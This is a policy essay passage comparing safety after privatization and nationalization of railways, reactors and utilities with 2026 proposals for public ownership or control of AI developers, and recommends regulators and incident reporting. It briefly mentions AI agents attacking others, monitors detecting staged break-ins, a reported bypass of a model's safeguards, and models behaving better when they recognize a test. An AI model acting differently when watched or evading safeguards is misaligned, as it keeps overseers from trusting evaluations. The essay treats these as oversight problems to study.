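Rapid change weakens both methods. A reactor keeps much the same design for decades, whereas an AI developer replaces its main model within months. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing models in its GPT-5.6 Sol family, and by October its flagship was GPT-6 Astra. A difference between two developers this year may therefore be of little use for predicting next year. An incident that was harmless with one model might also be serious with its successor.

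A final mismatch is that much of the harm from AI may fall on people with no connection to the developer. The company's records would not include the victims of a hacked website, or of a weapon that a model helped somebody design, unless someone traced the harm back to the model. Hausman's warning about limited liability applies to any company whose worst accident would cost more than the company is worth.

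Better data could remove some of these obstacles. Developers would need to report incidents to a public body promptly and under common definitions, along with the hours their agents ran in training, in testing and for customers. They could estimate *d* by staging incidents. If testers stage 50 break-ins and the monitors catch 30, the monitors detect about 60 percent, so 12 recorded incidents probably mean about 20 real ones, provided the staged break-ins are as hard to spot as real ones. Data collection would have to start well before any change of ownership or regulation, and include firms that the change would not affect.

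Comparable data is starting to appear. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, one team assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. If METR or a regulator repeated this every year with the same methods, the results could show which firms were improving.

AI also has an advantage over railways and reactors, because researchers can put a model back into the situation where it misbehaved, run it a thousand times, and test a rival's model in the same situation. This could supply in a few days the numbers that Evans waited decades for. The main difficulty is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report that its models may do so more often than the company believes.

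### Two ways to read the nuclear result

The American reactors support a reasonable argument for leaving AI in private hands. As far as anyone can measure, safety did not decline under owners who depended on market prices, though many people had expected it to. None of the five conditions requires public ownership. A government can require licences, set reporting deadlines and send in inspectors while private companies run the business, which is roughly how Britain got its gas mains replaced. Public owners can also be harder to discipline, as the record of American water utilities suggests.

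But this argument relies on a regulator that frontier AI does not yet have. No American regulator can stop AI developers, and the European one may have no authority over their tests. The argument also relies on owners who lose a lot of money when a plant stops, whereas AI developers lose little when their agents attack somebody else. The reactor studies covered a mature technology and almost no public owners.

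The two arguments are compatible, since the first is about what good regulation could achieve and the second is about conditions in late 2026. On present evidence, the second better describes frontier AI. How long that remains true depends on how fast governments can build a capable regulator. The NRC was 24 years old when the first of the 48 reactors changed owners, whereas the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months. Its handling of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases will be the first real evidence of whether the office can make a developer change how it tests a model, or can act only once the model is on sale.

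## Reading proposals for public ownership of AI developers against the record

Most of the cases so far involve a government selling to private owners, as with British Rail, or one private company selling to another, as with nearly all the American reactors. Several politicians and writers instead want the government to take ownership of part or all of the leading American AI developers, which are now private.

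### Why a takeover is not a sale in reverse

Reversing the measured effect of a sale can give a badly wrong prediction of what a government takeover would do. Suppose a state-owned company has 100 accidents a year. Private ownership would cut that by 10 percent in the long run, but the upheaval from any change of owner raises it by 10 percent for a few years. Researchers who study the years just after the sale count 99 accidents a year and report no effect. Accidents then settle at 90. If the government buys the company back, the private owner's advantage disappears and the upheaval returns, so accidents rise to 110.

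Suppose instead that private ownership raises accidents by 10 percent, while stricter inspection introduced with the sale lowers them by 10 percent. Researchers again count 99 accidents. A government that bought this company back and kept the inspectors would cut accidents to 90. A finding of "no change" after a sale is therefore consistent with a public takeover that raises accidents or one that lowers them. Britain's railway had both complications, since the sale greatly disrupted the industry and also brought in many more inspectors.

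Governments also sell companies that investors will buy, sometimes after making them more attractive. Britain kept its oldest reactors out of the British Energy sale and cleared the water companies' debts. Governments tend to take over companies that investors have abandoned, such as Penn Central and Railtrack. A company taken over at its lowest point will probably get safer under any owner, so takeovers tend to seem to improve safety more than they do.

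Some losses are also hard to undo. When Network Rail replaced Railtrack, it acquired the track, but the maintenance engineers worked for contractors until Network Rail took the work in-house two years later. Much of an AI laboratory's knowledge is held by its researchers, who can resign immediately after a takeover.

Britain's rail track is the closest thing to a direct test. Removing the shareholders there did no visible harm to safety and brought little visible improvement. But Network Rail took over a technology that engineers had studied for well over a century, and it could borrow with a government guarantee.

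### What people proposed in 2026

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that the government should turn the two companies into national laboratories if they fail in the financial markets. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders published the essay in August.

In June, Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would give a public fund half the stock of every large AI company. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

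Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). President Trump told TIME in late September that he would not nationalize the laboratories but might take stakes in them. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake. A month later, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for outright nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

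A government can also gain control of AI developers without owning them, which people call soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects this to happen in stages. The government would first demand information about new models, then a say in who may use them, and then secure facilities and classified work. It would seize a company only if all this failed or a crisis occurred.

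| Proposal | Owner | Budget | Structure | Safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | Federal government replaces investors | Congress replaces investors; civil-service pay | Research split from computing | Oversight by Congress; no separate body named |
| Half the shares | Half to a public fund | No new money; the fund may not rescue a company | AI split from other businesses within 90 days | None created |
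| A 5 percent stake | Almost unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Soft nationalization | Unchanged | More defence contracts | Some work moves into secure facilities | Government influence over releases, without settled authority |

The plan for national laboratories would change nearly everything at once, so the effect of any one change would be as hard to isolate as it was in the sale of British Rail. The selection problem would also arise, because the plan applies only to companies that have failed.

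Neither that essay nor the senator's bill cites research on safety after privatization. The closest thing to evidence from another industry is the claim by Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, that the Norwegian wealth fund's oil shares have not made oil companies greener and have made the government slower to act on climate change. The comparison is loose because the fund invests only abroad, the state holds its shares in Norway's own oil company separately, and the claim concerns pollution policy rather than accidents.

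### Half the shares

Under the bill, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and hand them to the fund, so existing owners would keep half the company. The fund would receive half of each class of stock, including any class with extra votes. Seven commissioners would vote the shares and choose directors. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. One commissioner would represent public safety or national security.

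Senator Sanders says the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", but with exactly half the votes, the commissioners' directors could block decisions without being able to make them. A halt often requires a new decision, so to stop a dangerous experiment that was already running, they would need at least one vote from the other side.

The commissioners would have to pursue five goals, including public safety and financial solvency, and the bill does not rank them. It protects their directors from lawsuits when they put those goals ahead of profit, which is an advantage over an ordinary board. But the commissioners could not use their votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This rule makes sense for prices, though it might also prevent them from slowing all the developers down together, when each company would lose the least by slowing down.

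The promised payments to households could instead weaken safety. Senator Sanders estimated that Americans would at first receive about $1,000 each a year, or $340 billion for 340 million people. The bill lets Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, so the fund would have to be worth at least $6.8 trillion. The fund could not sell shares, and he said the money would come from company dividends. Because the fund would own only half the shares, companies would have to pay about $680 billion a year in dividends. Sanders conceded that many AI firms are not yet profitable. English water companies paid dividends while their debts grew and their sewers needed repair, and an AI company under pressure to fund household payments could neglect safety in the same way.

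Another problem is that the 90-day deadline for splitting AI from other businesses is alarmingly short. British Rail's restructuring took about three years and still left nobody in charge of both wheels and rails. A company such as Google would have three months to decide which security staff, computers and duties went with the AI business.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with such a large stake would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could find the money elsewhere. Britain had to rescue British Energy even after selling it. A failed AI developer's models would need guarding too, so some rescue might be justified whether the developer was publicly or privately owned.

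### Small stakes and control without ownership

Nathan Sanders and Schneier's main objection to public shareholdings is that a government would want its shares to rise, and so would regulate less strictly. This incentive grows with the size of the stake. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $20 billion of harm to the public but lower AI companies' value by $100 billion. A government with a 5 percent stake would lose $5 billion on paper, so if it counted only public harm and its own shares, it would still adopt the rule. With a 50 percent stake it would lose $50 billion and might reject the rule.

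The temptation is real. A Reuters columnist calculates that the government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, bought for $10 billion in August 2025, is now worth $50 billion.

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes keeping any public stake in a separate fund with limited votes or none, outside the ministries that regulate AI or buy it. That reduces the conflict of interest, but it also removes the government's power as a shareholder to stop anything. A passive 5 percent stake should have hardly any effect on safety, good or bad. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes for their civic benefits. Those benefits may be a sound reason to want a stake, but they are separate from its effect on safety.

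The cases suggest that changing the regulator matters more than changing the owner, and soft nationalization comes closest to changing only the regulator. Its first test was not encouraging. In mid-2026 the US government had Anthropic restrict access to a new model, Fable 5, because officials, reportedly alerted by Amazon's cloud business, believed somebody had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify the restriction. Officials can evidently hold back a release, but The Cairo Review finds it unclear who has the authority to decide. An executive order in June had set up only a voluntary scheme, in which developers may give the government early access to a model for 30 days.

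An improvised decision of this kind has little in common with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to let a reactor restart, because the NRC could tell Salem's owner which 43 problems to fix. A developer that does not know who is stopping it, or on what evidence, cannot easily fix the problem. The same officials may also want the model for spying or defence, which could lead them either to rush its release or to delay it.

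### A takeover, step by step

Suppose AI shares collapse and the government buys three laboratories. It merges them into one project owned by a federal department and pays a contractor to run it. A cloud company still owns the data centres, and the armed forces are the first customer. This is a likely outcome of Schneier and Sanders's plan, because contractors already run nearly all of the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

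Merging the laboratories could improve safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that training the most advanced models at a single site, with several decision-makers, would probably be safer and less open to misuse. The project it describes is led by the United States and includes allied governments, because rivals might respond to a purely national project by racing. Three laboratories that no longer compete also have less reason to hurry. But a merger creates new boundaries that warnings have to cross.

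| Where information has to pass | What could go wrong | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| From researchers to the contractor's managers | Managers cannot judge the warning, or put the schedule first | The cracked rail at Welham Green |
| Between the three former laboratories | Each records incidents in its own way | Railtrack's separate defect records |
| From the contractor to the department | The contract rewards a low number of incidents | Injury reports at Network Rail |
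| From the cloud company to a safety regulator | The company treats what it sees as confidential to its client | The water laboratory at Walkerton |
| Between the project and the armed forces | Nobody answers for the model and its tools together | Wheels and rails before Hatfield |

Even if nine in ten warnings get across each boundary, only 66 percent get across four. A direct line from researchers to the regulator that catches half of the lost warnings would raise this to 83 percent.

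Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes channels for raising safety concerns within a government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. She takes no position on whether the government should start one. Technical teams would report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk team. Researchers who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous while a representative argued their case. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time for a message from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

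Staff would probably start leaving before the merger was complete. Schneier and Sanders want to match pay to the civil service and accept that some people will go elsewhere. A contractor could pay more, but it could hardly replace shares that might have made an employee rich. Security clearances generally require American citizenship, so a classified project would also lose many foreign researchers. Other researchers would refuse military work. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized laboratory in China could fall behind if its best researchers left, however much computing power the state gave it.

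Safety depends less on how many people leave than on which people leave. An AI project might depend on two or three people who understand how its monitoring works, as British Energy depended on single experts in some subjects. Private ownership does not guarantee that such people will stay. Ackerman describes a researcher, Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

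Several people could claim the right to order a halt, including the contractor's director, the head of the department and the president. The cloud company could also cut off the computers. Each might therefore wait for another to act, especially if the armed forces were expecting the model by a certain date. Hastings-Woodhouse would let both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause. She would also have Congress create a board of technical experts that must approve each new model before the project trains it.

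The Millstone case suggests that this approval would be more useful than the emergency pause, because the NRC found it much easier to keep a reactor closed than to close a running one. If every new training run needs permission, the board has that stronger position each time, because the project cannot continue without approval.

It is least clear who would inspect the project. The department would supervise the contractor, but it would also want the model to succeed. Congress would depend heavily on what the department told it. The United States has faced this problem at its nuclear weapons sites, and in 1988 Congress created an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can investigate and recommend changes but cannot order them. A secret AI project might have even less scrutiny, and the public could lose the incomplete incident reports that developers publish now.

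### Profit and self-regulation

The best argument for public ownership is that a wholly public laboratory has no shareholders who gain when it skips a safety test. In the model by Hart and colleagues, this argument grows stronger as quality becomes harder to specify in contracts and rules. AI safety is much harder to specify than the thickness of a steel lid, so on this point the case for public ownership is stronger in AI than it was in nuclear power.

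But managers can neglect safety even when they have no shareholders to please. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which had none, shut all five of its working reactors over safety problems. Hiring a contractor to run a public facility also restores the profit motive, because a contractor on a fixed fee keeps whatever it does not spend. The same model predicts that public employees will do too little to improve quality. That matters more in AI than on a railway, because a track owner can do much to keep its track safe by carefully applying known methods, while AI developers still have to invent methods for making their most capable models reliable. The argument for public ownership is therefore strongest for a laboratory that the government both owns and staffs. It has almost no force for a 5 percent stake, because private investors still hold the other 95 percent.

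Opponents reply that a state may regulate itself weakly. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues more broadly that calls for central control accompany every major new technology. The evidence is better for the worry about weak self-regulation. For example, Konisky and Teodoro found that American public utilities broke environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized. The federal Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until the mid-1970s, when Congress broke it up and created the NRC.

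A state that owns an AI developer can avoid policing itself by assigning inspection to a body that does not answer to the owner. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the reactors of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, and Britain's Office of Rail and Road has served formal notices on state-owned Network Rail. Private AI developers also largely police themselves now, so a public project with an independent regulator could be an improvement.

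The NRC and ORR both regulate many companies besides the state's own operator, which gives them staff, methods and a standard of comparison that do not depend on it. If the government merged every leading AI laboratory, the AI regulator would have only one organization to inspect, and its inspectors would have nowhere else to learn what good practice looked like. This is a serious argument against merging them all, even for someone who favours public ownership.

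### What to build under either owner

The cases support having a safety regulator that can refuse permission for a developer's next step, such as training a larger model or giving agents access to the internet. The regulator should be separate from any department that owns shares in AI companies, runs an AI laboratory or buys a laboratory's models. It also needs on-site inspectors who can talk directly to researchers.

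Anyone who finds a serious fault, including contractors and cloud companies, should have to report it to that regulator. Walkerton needed only a one-sentence rule of this kind. The rule should come with common definitions, and managers' pay should not depend on a low number of reports, or reporting will fall off as it did at Network Rail. One named organization should be responsible for how the model works together with the computers that host it and the tools it can use, as the system manager is for a British gas network.

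Safety work also needs funding that continues in bad years, as it did for the replacement of Britain's gas mains. A private AI developer could pay into a protected fund for monitoring and for guarding its models if the company failed. A public developer could have a separate safety budget that its managers could not spend on other things. Kalash suggests that developers deposit safety documents with a third party, which would help whoever had to take over.

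A rule like the one in British nuclear site licences should require the owner to show, before a reorganization, which skills it cannot lose and who will replace the people leaving. Independent checks should continue when work moves in-house, because Network Rail dropped them and then missed the faults at Grayrigg.

Governments should also make these changes one at a time where they can, starting with the regulator and incident reporting. A takeover during a financial crisis would leave no time to set up either, and a regulator that already knew the laboratories could tell the new owner which of their problems were urgent.
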